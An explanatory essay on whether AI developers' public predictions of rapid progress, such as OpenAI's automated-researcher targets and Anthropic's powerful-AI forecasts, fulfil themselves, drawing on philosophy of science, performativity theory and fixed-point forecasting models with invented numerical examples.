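# Self-fulfilling effects of AI developers' public predictions of rapid progress

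## What AI developers say publicly about the pace of progress

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly publish dates, targets and planning assumptions that show how fast they expect it to improve. Investors, rival companies and governments make decisions based partly on these predictions. Some of those decisions, such as paying for more computing power or speeding up permits for power plants, could make the predicted technology arrive sooner. A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps make it true, and it is an open question how far this applies to the AI companies' predictions.

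Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models. All three have published predictions with dates. Their announcements (public statements about the future pace of AI) range from conference remarks to a formal submission to the White House.

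### What the dates refer to

Many of the predicted dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Developers define the term differently. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

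Anthropic instead uses the term "powerful AI". In a submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) described such systems as having four properties: intellect that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, the ability to use every interface available to a person working at a computer, the ability to work autonomously on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and the ability to control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. A system could outperform ordinary workers in most jobs and fall well short of a Nobel laureate, so two companies that name the same year may be predicting different things.

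A timeline is a predicted date for reaching a given level of AI capability, or a probability distribution over dates, which carries more information. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the median date for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution at 2052, with a 15% chance of arrival by 2036. Two years later she had moved the median to 2040. Developers usually give the public a single date or a window of a year or two.

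OpenAI's best-known dates are for an automated AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas an automated "research intern" carries out tasks that a person has defined. The milestone matters because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Taken to its extreme, this feedback loop becomes recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked on a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and gave the date for the automated researcher instead.

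### Forecasts, goals, working assumptions and warnings

In March 2025, Anthropic made a forecast about powerful AI at three different strengths. In its submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", a term that ends in January 2029. A page later, it wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarised the same submission with the words "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary turned the earliest plausible date into the expected one, so an official who read only the summary would have seen a firmer and narrower prediction than the dated one in the submission.

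In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that AI would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. OpenAI added that it could be wrong.

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI announced goals, which, unlike predictions, do not turn out to be false if they are missed. In his written recap, Sam Altman listed an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and conceded that "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal, and it reported "strong progress" toward the 2028 goal. It defined the intern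 as a system that works under human direction on research tasks that people have clearly specified, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

Listeners treat a company's goals partly as forecasts, because companies rarely publish deadlines they think are hopeless. For example, a writer at The Information heard the same livestream and took away a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

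Google DeepMind's paper of April 2025 contains neither a deadline nor a firm forecast. It rests on working assumptions, propositions that a planner adopts as a basis for planning, whether or not anyone believes them. Shah and colleagues list five:

- Developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which combines growing amounts of computing and data with learning and search.
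- AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the most capable humans.
- Timelines are uncertain, and it is "plausible" that powerful AI arrives by 2030.
- AI that automates research could set off accelerating growth in AI capability.
- Capability will not leap suddenly unless the inputs to it do.

Because the 2030 date means time may be short, the DeepMind team concentrate on safety measures that a developer could apply quickly to today's training methods, and they leave slower foundational research aside. Even a one-in-ten chance that the date is right might be enough to justify this plan, if being caught unprepared would be sufficiently bad.

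The team call these "assumptions and beliefs" and argue for each at length. For the first, they cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and a study that found this growth could plausibly continue to 2030. They also say that if progress within the paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. Many of their plans would no longer fit if a new paradigm took over.

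Warnings describe a bad outcome so that someone will prevent it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark began with a trend: the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months. If the trend holds, they wrote, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. That much is a conditional forecast. The warning they built on it is that systems able to create their own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control, and that the world should therefore have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Fortune's readers got a stronger message from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, whose headline had Anthropic urging a global pause outright. Pachocki was blunter than Anthropic in September. He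 wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reports. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.)

Announcements often mix these types of statement. Altman and Pachocki (2026) do so in *Built for broad benefit*, posted on 8 June. The first of the three company goals they list is to build an automated AI researcher. They then give a tentative forecast, an "internal belief" that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with human researchers. They also say that sufficient progress on alignment will need AI systems to work on the problem alongside people, an assumption their safety plan depends on. They warn that automating everything would be dangerous, and they ask for an international organisation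 that could help the world to slow frontier development when needed.

News outlets interpreted OpenAI's post differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* presented it as a retreat from full autonomy. Two days after the post, Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI was "predicting" that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. The Decoder's reading is closer to the text, which said that AI may do a "significant fraction" of research in tandem with humans, not that it would build its successors with little human help. But the retreat was partial at most. Three months later, OpenAI again wrote of "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", still under human supervision but without the qualifiers "may" and "significant fraction".

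### Whom the announcements address

Investors hear the predicted dates alongside requests for money. Altman's October 2025 recap presented the research goals with about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments, which he justified by the growth he expected in capability and revenue. In early June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their essays on self-improving AI, they also announced that they had filed preliminary applications to list their shares, according to Daily Sabah. Google may be another example, but the evidence is weaker. *2027*, from therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, describes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, telling an earnings call on 28 October 2026 that he expected AI to further speed up Google's AI development over the next twelve months.

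Developers also predict rapid progress when speaking to customers. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman, speaking at an Amazon Web Services event in December 2026, predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027. OpenAI and Amazon used the same event to announce joint services for businesses. The appeal to recruits is mostly implicit. A researcher who believes the March 2028 date has little time left to do the work by hand, which is a reason to join soon.

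The developers mostly ask their rivals for restraint. OpenAI wanted frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce race dynamics, in which each company speeds up or cuts precautions because it expects the others to. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI also asked the general public for an informed debate about where the technology is heading.

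Developers make the most requests of government officials, and some of these requests would speed up AI development while others would slow it. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to build up its capacity to test powerful models, tighten controls on chip exports, consider a target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and bring AI into every federal workflow that handles text, images, audio or video. The power target would speed up American AI development, and the export controls aim to slow down other countries'. Fifteen months later Anthropic wanted governments and laboratories to prepare a way of slowing all developers. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop in a policy post that cites the early evidence of AI-driven research acceleration. Developers can thus use an expectation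 of rapid progress to support requests to build faster or to prepare to slow down, and the effect of an announcement depends a good deal on which request its audience acts on.

### Disagreement over the dates

Developers' forecasts differ, even within one laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). That points to 2028 or 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg thinks AGI will probably arrive by about the start of that range. Inc. Russia reports that in late November 2026 he raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. A year and a half earlier, the DeepMind paper he co-wrote described AGI by 2030 only as "plausible", a working assumption that may reveal little about what each co-author expects.

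The companies' own documents also describe slower futures. Anthropic described one in which the trend stalls because returns to scale diminish or chips and electricity run short, though it thought this unlikely and included it "for completeness". OpenAI described two schools of thought without choosing between them. One holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, with time for society to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop at a speed humanity has not seen before.

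Critics outside these companies tend to question their motives. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines, Daily Sabah reports. Gary Marcus, an academic and persistent critic of AI hype, says the talk of a slowdown looks like "pre-IPO marketing". The timing of the share filings gives these charges some weight, but a company can profit from a prediction that is also accurate. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, thinks the focus on future dangers is misplaced because the real ones (job losses, surveillance, concentrated power) are already here.

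### Two common readings

Many people who hear these announcements take them as neutral forecasts. They assume that the developer is reporting what its evidence suggests, as an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and that AI would have advanced at the same speed if the company had said nothing. OpenAI invited this interpretation when it said of its 2028 expectation that "this is what our research progress appears to indicate".

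Others see the announcements only as planning devices. On this view, a date lets a company schedule staff, chips and safety research without committing anyone to a belief about the future. Altman's remark that OpenAI might totally fail fits this view, as does Shah and colleagues' explanation that they assumed the current paradigm would continue partly "as a matter of pragmatism". The two readings differ on whether developers mean what they say, but under both, publishing a date should not affect when the technology arrives.

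## Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and performative predictions

A bank run is the standard example of a prediction that changes its own outcome. A sound bank keeps enough cash to pay some of its customers, but not all of them at once. If a rumour that the bank is insolvent leads everyone to withdraw their money at once, the bank fails and the rumour comes true. Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false belief true. The bank was a fictitious "parable", as Biggs (2009) points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, and Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination.

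A self-defeating prophecy is correct at first but sets off behaviour that makes it false. In *Reactivity in the human sciences*, Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) give the example of an epidemic forecast that changes how people socialise and so keeps the epidemic contained.

Merton's condition that the belief is false at the outset makes sense for the bank, because the rumour is about whether the bank is solvent now, which an auditor could check on the morning of the run. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is about something that did not exist when the company announced it in October 2025, and its arrival depended partly on later chip purchases and hiring. Probably no fact at the time made the date wrong, and OpenAI had only some chance, say 20%, of meeting the target if it didn't announce it. If the announcement raised that chance to 30%, it helped to bring about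 what it predicted, even though nobody could have called the prediction false when it was made.

A well-founded forecast can have this effect as easily as a baseless one. Merton's condition therefore excludes what may be the most common case in AI, where a developer's forecast is roughly right about the pace of progress and also speeds it up.

### Reflexive predictions

Philosophers of science took up the subject under the name "reflexive predictions". Roger Buck's example from 1963 is an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes. Buck set four conditions for calling a prediction reflexive, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reports:

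- It would have had a different truth value if its status, public or private, had been different.
- The people involved needed it to have that status in order to hold the beliefs that moved them.
- They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

The last condition fits AI announcements badly. A company that publishes a bold date while raising money expects investors to respond, and most observers expect this too.

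Romanos (1973) offered a looser definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates or spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, takes Romanos to mean that publication must be sufficient for the outcome, and objects that this counts too many predictions as reflexive. For example, a forecast of collapse might be enough to ruin a bank that would have collapsed that week anyway, but such a forecast is not self-fulfilling in the usual sense. Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly* reflexive if publishing it is sufficient to change its truth value from what it would otherwise have been.

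The strong definition excludes too much, as Kopec shows with an imaginary election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide. If an analyst keeps quiet, Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of about one in a thousand. If she announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Smith then needs all ten tosses, so Jones's chance of winning rises to about 999 in a thousand. But the announcement does not guarantee a different winner, so the prediction is not reflexive under the strong definition.

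Kopec's answer is the *weakly* reflexive prediction, where publication need only change the probability of the predicted event. Write O for the event and D for publication. The prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if

Pr(O | D) > Pr(O | not D)

and weakly self-frustrating if the inequality runs the other way. The effect comes in degrees, from a nudge to the near-reversal in the election.

For AI, the inequality needs to be read causally, because developers may publish bold dates mainly when their unreleased results are good. Capabilities would then tend to follow announcements even if nobody read them. The relevant comparison is between a company that publishes a prediction and the same company, with the same results, keeping quiet.

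Harel thinks that definitions based on publication miss what matters, which is how people react to what they have come to believe. He imagines a scientist whose theory predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because the scientist is well known, without believing or disbelieving it, and their stories bring the total up to the predicted number. Romanos and Kopec would have to call this prediction self-fulfilling. Harel's own account applies to a theory, the predictions that follow from it and a group of people. The theory is self-fulfilling if:

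1. its earlier predictions of some quantity were false and its later predictions of the same quantity are true;
2. the group believes the later predictions;
3. that belief explains how the group reacts;
4. the reaction is causally sufficient to make the later predictions true.

The definition of self-defeating reactivity swaps "true" and "false" in the first and last conditions. This account is attractive because it compares earlier predictions with later ones. A scientist can check both, and doesn't have to ask what would have happened if nobody had published.

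This definition is hard to apply to AI timelines. A predicted date for AGI usually has no earlier predictions of the same quantity to compare it with. The trend in task length that Anthropic cited fits better, since it yields a new prediction every few months, but no plausible reaction by investors would be *sufficient* to keep the trend going if the research stalled. The belief requirement also seems too strict. A rival that privately thinks a date is absurd may still match the spending because it expects other companies' investors to take the date seriously. Kopec's weak definition handles these problems better, but it relies on a comparison that nobody can observe directly.

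### From Austin to Ortmann

"Performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he first distinguished utterances that report a fact ("the door is open") from those that perform an action ("I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow"). He then gave up the distinction because reporting a fact is also doing something, such as informing or reminding someone. Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, reads this change as a deliberate step towards Austin's better-known account of three things a speaker does at once. OpenAI's October 2025 livestream can illustrate that account.

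The *locutionary* act is OpenAI's saying of meaningful words. The *illocutionary* act is what OpenAI did in saying them, which depends on convention. It set a public goal but did not promise to meet it, since Altman said the company might totally fail. The *perlocutionary* act is what OpenAI brought about by saying them, for instance persuading an investor or alarming an official. Austin called later, unintended consequences "sequels". If a rival had moved its own deadline forward after the livestream, that would have been a sequel.

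Forecasting, setting a goal and warning are different illocutionary acts, meaning things a speaker does in saying something. Whether a statement fulfils itself depends on its perlocutionary effects, which follow from how hearers respond. Altman could choose to call March 2028 a goal, but that choice did not determine how the date would affect other people's plans.

Sociologists of economics gave the word a further meaning. Donald MacKenzie studied the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. As traders adopted the formula in the 1970s, actual prices moved towards the prices it implied. In 2006 he distinguished four kinds of performativity:

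- *Generic*: people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use some aspect of economics.
- *Effective*: their use of it has an effect on economic processes.
- *Barnesian* (after the sociologist Barry Barnes): the effect makes the economy more like the theory's picture of it.
- *Counterperformative*: the effect makes the economy less like that picture.

Marti and Gond (2018) stress in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?* that Barnesian cases are a subset of effective ones, and effective cases a subset of generic ones. Managers sometimes choose a theory only to justify what they already planned to do, so the theory is used but has no effect. The AI equivalent would be a company that quotes a rival's AGI date in the press release for a data centre it had already decided to build.

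Ortmann has three objections to MacKenzie's scheme. First, it depends on a theory being used, but Austin had shown that making a statement is distinct from its consequences. An economist who asserts a theory has made an assertion even if nobody takes it up. Second, the line between generic and effective performativity is unclear. Traders are part of the market, so when they switch to a new model, the market has already changed. Third, the scheme covers only economics, and it is hard to say who the "participants" in a remote astronomical process would be.

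His replacement classifies statements by the effects of making them public. A statement is *generically* performative if making it public has any effect on the world. It is *reflexively* performative if the effect changes the thing described in a way that affects how true or accurate the description is. It is *constitutively* performative if the utterance creates the thing it refers to, as "I resign" does. Reclassifying Pluto is only generically performative, because it may lead teachers to change their lessons but doesn't change Pluto. Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions are both reflexively performative.

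This makes it necessary to specify what a statement refers to. Ortmann argues that the Black–Scholes formula can be read as pure advice about which price is rational under certain assumptions. Read that way, the formula was as correct before traders adopted it as afterwards, and its effect on markets was merely generic. Anthropic's forecast that AI could do weeks-long tasks in 2027 if the trend in task length holds can likewise be read as a claim only about what follows from the trend. Investors who read it may pay for the computing power that keeps the trend going, but their money doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. It does affect whether AI will do weeks of work in 2027, which is the unconditional prediction many readers will have taken away.

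OpenAI's announcement of its research goal is also a mixed case. It was constitutive because it gave the company a public goal. It may also have been reflexive, since the publicity could have changed the odds of reaching that goal.

### Performative power

The effect of a prediction depends partly on who makes it. If a private individual predicts that a bank will collapse tomorrow, probably nothing happens, but customers may rush to withdraw their money if the prediction comes from an influential think tank, backed by prominent economists and repeated in the news media. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science*, which gives this example, attributes the difference to performative power, the capacity of a statement to influence what it describes. This power depends on reach (how many people encounter the statement, and who they are), acceptance (how far they believe it and act on it)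 and relevance (whether it bears on their interests and on choices that could affect the outcome). High performative power requires all three. For example, a forecast that a cryptocurrency's price is about to soar has no effect if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they firmly believe it.

If an unknown blogger had posted "There will be a true automated AI researcher by March 2028" on the day of OpenAI's livestream, the post might have reached a few dozen people. OpenAI could spread the prediction through the livestream, its chief executive's own account and the technology press. The difference in how readily people would believe the two sources is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI can see unreleased results but many listeners discount a company's optimism about its own products. People can also act on a prediction without fully believing it. An investor who gives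 the date a one-in-ten chance may still find an investment worthwhile.

The two predictions probably differed most in how relevant they were to their audiences. OpenAI's audience included people who could finance data centres, change jobs or redirect a competing laboratory, and OpenAI was asking some of them to help achieve what it predicted. Most of the blogger's readers could do nothing about the date even if they were sure of it.

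Van Basshuysen attributes the power to the prediction as a type, which spreads through individual copies. If the blogger repeats OpenAI's date a week later, the post is another copy and slightly extends the original's reach. Similar predictions from different sources can also reinforce one another. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that public debt above 90% of GDP was associated with negative growth, and politicians used the finding to defend austerity. Several other economists published results that agreed. Then Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and various methodological flaws in the original paper. Van Basshuysen worries about this kind of power, which is out of proportion to the quality of the evidence. When several AI companies name dates within a few years of each other, each date can seem to confirm the others, even if they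 all rest on the same trend lines.

People can also come to accept a prediction after it is published. Marti and Gond argue that a theory becomes self-fulfilling when it leads some people to experiment with new practices, the experiments produce visible results that the accepted view had ruled out, and those results persuade most others to change what they do. They cite the dot-com boom, in which people who believed in internet companies bought shares and the price rose, which could persuade others to buy. A developer's predicted date could gain credibility in the same way if the spending it attracts leads to impressive models.

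Van Basshuysen measures performative power by comparing the actual outcome with a baseline, the outcome if nobody had issued the prediction. For a recession forecast, he plots the announced probability on one axis and the resulting probability of a recession on the other. The baseline is flat, and the area between it and the actual curve is the forecast's performative power. The curve may rise gently or jump at a tipping point, as in a bank run, where little happens until a critical mass of customers panics. He concedes that the baseline is hard to estimate in practice, though statistical methods such as synthetic controls, which approximate the missing case by combining comparable ones, might help.

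### Hard cases

Suppose OpenAI would have had its automated researcher by March 2028 with or without the announcement. Then the prediction was never false, so it fails Merton's test. It also fails Kopec's strong test, because publishing it didn't change whether it came true. It might still pass on Romanos's definition, if the money it attracted would have been enough on its own to produce the researcher by that date. Kopec seems right not to count this case as self-fulfilling.

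The weak definition is more awkward here because it describes a tendency and doesn't settle what happened in a particular case. If the announcement raised the chance that the system would arrive on time from 60% to 70%, and the system did, the prediction was weakly self-fulfilling. But if publicity never delays a system, six out of seven such systems would have arrived on time anyway. It is much harder to show that the announcement caused an on-time arrival than that it made one more likely.

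**A capability can arrive after the predicted date but sooner than it would have without the prediction.** Suppose a developer announces a system for March 2028, and it arrives in June 2030 but would have taken until December 2032 without the announcement. The announcement brought the system forward by two and a half years, but the prediction is false and would have been false even if the company had kept quiet. It therefore did not fulfil itself under Merton's definition, Buck's definition or Kopec's strong definition. Even the weak definition applies only if publication made arrival by March 2028 more likely, which it could not have done if no amount of money would have been enough to build the system by then.

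This is *acceleration without fulfilment*, and it may matter more for AI policy than fulfilment itself. MacKenzie's and Ortmann's definitions cover it because they consider how closely a forecast matches the outcome, as well as whether it comes true. The forecast was wrong by two years and three months, when it would otherwise have been wrong by four years and nine months. This also counts as performative power, since the outcome moved a long way from the baseline. Anyone who checks only whether the company hit its date may wrongly conclude that the forecast had no effect.

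Whether acceleration fulfils or defeats a forecast also depends on the forecast's wording. Acceleration can only make a prediction that something will happen *by* 2040 more likely to come true, but a prediction that it will happen *in* 2040 becomes false if the reaction brings it forward to 2035.

**Some forecasters hope their predictions will fail.** Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the prediction and invents a technology that can. Harel's real example is the snow leopard. Scientists once expected it to go extinct soon, but governments and other organisations stepped in, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel counts both predictions as self-defeating, and both helped prevent the outcome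 they predicted. However, anyone who issues a warning faces the problem that one that worked looks much like one that was wrong from the start.

AI warnings are harder to classify because they usually contain two predictions. Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, for example, raised the possibility that such systems could arrive early and that people could lose control of them. An official who takes it seriously might fund safety research, which makes loss of control less likely, and might also fund more domestic computing power, which makes the systems arrive sooner. The prediction about loss of control would then be self-defeating, and the prediction about early arrival would be self-fulfilling. Harel allows that one theory could be both, for different sets of predictions, but says he struggles to think of actual examples. A warning about AI could well be one. The term "self-fulfilling"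 therefore has to describe a particular prediction, since the same document can also contain a self-defeating one.

OpenAI itself judged that it had met its September 2026 goal of a research intern. Whether this counts as fulfilment depends on what "intern" refers to. Ortmann contrasts an economist who asserts that a bank is unstable with a public servant who declares it insolvent by an administrative act. The economist can be wrong and affects the bank only if customers believe the claim, whereas the public servant's declaration determines the bank's status by convention.

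If "research intern" has a fixed meaning that outsiders could check, OpenAI is in the economist's position and its claim is true or false. If it means whatever OpenAI chooses to call an intern, the company is closer to the public servant, and the announcement largely makes itself true. OpenAI's published definition of the intern gives outsiders something to test. But the company also chose the measurements, and a public deadline gives any company a reason to interpret a borderline result generously. Publishing a goal could therefore raise the chance that the company *declares* success by more than it raises the chance that the system exists.

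Declaring the 2026 goal met can give the 2028 prediction more performative power. Merton observed, in a line that Marti and Gond quote, that a believer "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right". Investors who accept that OpenAI met its 2026 goal on time have a reason to take the 2028 date more seriously, whether or not the intern would have passed an outside test.

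## When a forecast that changes its own outcome can still be correct

If publishing a forecast changes what happens, the forecaster has to allow for that change to be right. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this was generally impossible. Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast that the main road into a city will jam at eight tomorrow morning. Drivers take the back roads, and the main road stays clear. If the service instead predicts a clear road, the drivers come back and jam it. Drivers react to each corrected forecast, so the service has to correct it again, without end. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train, with each man trying to guess where the other will get off.

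In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a correct public forecast can exist despite the regress. The traffic service could forecast a moderate delay on the main road, chosen so that enough drivers go elsewhere to produce exactly that delay. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

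### Why a fixed point exists

Simon's election example shows the reasoning without algebra. A pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's vote share. Some voters then back the likely winner and others rally to the underdog, so the actual share depends on the published one. A graph can show this dependence as a curve, with the published share on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the two shares are equal there.

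If the pollster publishes 0%, the candidate gets 0% or more, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the pollster publishes 100%, the candidate gets 100% or less, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve drawn between those two points without lifting the pen must touch the diagonal somewhere. Where they touch, the published share equals the actual share.

The argument requires outcomes to be *bounded*, meaning they stay within the range of forecasts the pollster could publish, and reactions to be *continuous*, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the idea to several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a correct forecast may exist even where reactions jump.

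The philosopher Roger Buck thought the result depended on the corrections converging, so that the forecast eventually matches what happens once the public reacts to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. A forecaster who knows how people will react can work out the fixed point, meaning the forecast that is still correct after they react, and publish it the first time, even if a series of corrections would never have reached it.

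### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *a* be the number of years to AGI that a developer announces, and A(*a*) the number of years AGI then takes. Without an announcement, AGI takes 10 years. Whether an announcement can come true depends on how people react to it, and the answer differs greatly across three possible reactions.

**Gradual response.** Investors spend a little more the earlier the announced date is. Every year that the developer takes off the ten-year figure brings AGI forward by 0.3 years:

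A(*a*) = 10 − 0.3(10 − *a*)

If the developer announces that AGI will take 2 years, it takes 7.6. The forecast is wrong by 5.6 years but brings AGI forward by 2.4, so it accelerates progress without fulfilling itself. If the developer had announced 7.6 years instead, investors would have spent less and AGI would have taken 9.28 years. Announcing 9.28 years gives about 9.8, and further corrections bring the result closer to 10. The only correct forecast is 10 years, which is also the only one that doesn't affect when AGI arrives.

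**Funding threshold.** Investors will pay for a huge set of data centres only if they expect AGI within six years, and the data centres would halve the time it takes:

A(*a*) = 5 if *a* is at most 6, and 10 otherwise

Suppose AGI arrives in 5 years if developers forecast either 2 or 5 years, and in 10 years if they forecast 10. The 5-year and 10-year forecasts are then both correct. The 2-year forecast speeds AGI up as much as the 5-year forecast does, but it is three years too early.

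**Alarm threshold.** A near date alarms governments, which hold development to its ordinary pace. A distant date reassures them, so they approve power stations and data centres quickly and AGI arrives sooner:

A(*a*) = 10 if *a* is at most 6, and 5 otherwise

No forecast is correct in this case, because every forecast of a short wait produces a long one and vice versa, so Morgenstern's pessimism is justified here.

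| Years announced | Gradual response | Funding threshold | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 8.5 | **5** | 10 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | **10** | **10** | 5 |

The figures in bold are the correct forecasts.

The alarm threshold has no correct forecast because the time to AGI jumps when the announced figure reaches six years. Suppose instead that some governments are more easily alarmed than others, so that the time to AGI falls steadily from 10 years to 5 as the announced figure rises from 5.5 to 6.5. In that range A(*a*) = 10 − 5(*a* − 5.5), and announcing 6.25 years makes the time to AGI exactly 6.25 years. This version also illustrates the reply to Buck. If a developer first announces 6.2, which is very close to the correct forecast, the time to AGI becomes 6.5 years. If it then corrects its forecast to 6.5, the time becomes 5 years,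 and further corrections make it alternate between 10 and 5 indefinitely.

This kind of smoothing is plausible when many investors or officials decide separately. It is less plausible when the outcome depends on one decision, such as a government's vote on a law. The chance that the law passes might still vary smoothly with the forecast, but then 6.25 years would be correct only as an average, and AGI would arrive after either about 5 years or about 10.

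### What a short timeline needs in order to fulfil itself

Forecasts of 5 and 10 years can both be correct only if cutting five years from the announced wait also cuts five years from the actual wait, an average of one year for each year cut. The gradual response cuts only 0.3 years for each. With any steady response weaker than one for one, 10 is the only correct forecast, however short a wait the developer announces. A strongly self-fulfilling short timeline therefore needs more than a steady, weak response, such as a threshold at which a small change in the announced date releases a large amount of money.

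Another is mutual reinforcement. Suppose investors respond to one another as well as to the date. The announcement directly brings AGI forward by 0.3 years per year. Other investors notice the new money and add spending with a fraction *r* of that effect, which draws in further spending with a fraction *r* of theirs, and so on. The total is

0.3 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is 0.6 and only the ten-year forecast is correct. If *r* is 0.8, the total is 1.5, and announcing 9 years brings AGI in 8.5, sooner than forecast. This shortening must have a limit, so suppose that no amount of money can bring AGI closer than 5 years. Then forecasts of 5 and 10 years are both correct, as they were with the funding threshold, even though the response has no sudden jump.

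*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) makes a similar division between weak and strong feedback. It models a large group of people who each choose between two actions. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like customers in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. In a group with a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is, so the main difficulty is working out the correct forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one isn't, because the forecast gives people the shared expectation that decides what they do. The forecaster's main difficulty is then being believed. AI probably has both types. A company that buys chips because its rivals are buying them is a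 tracker, and an investor who thinks the field is overcrowded and backs something else is a hermit.

In the funding-threshold example, a developer cannot use accuracy to choose between announcing 5 years and 10, because either forecast would come true. If it announces 5, it can honestly say that it published its best estimate, but it will also have chosen when AGI arrives. It has to choose between the figures on other grounds, such as how much it would gain from early arrival or how long governments need to prepare.

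All of this assumes that the developer knows A(*a*). Palacio-Vera points out that the 1954 result requires forecasters to know both how people react and how far they will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone finding it. In the smoothed version of the alarm threshold, suppose a distant date reassures governments only half as much and brings AGI down to 7.5 years instead of 5. The correct forecast then moves from 6.25 to 7.5. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

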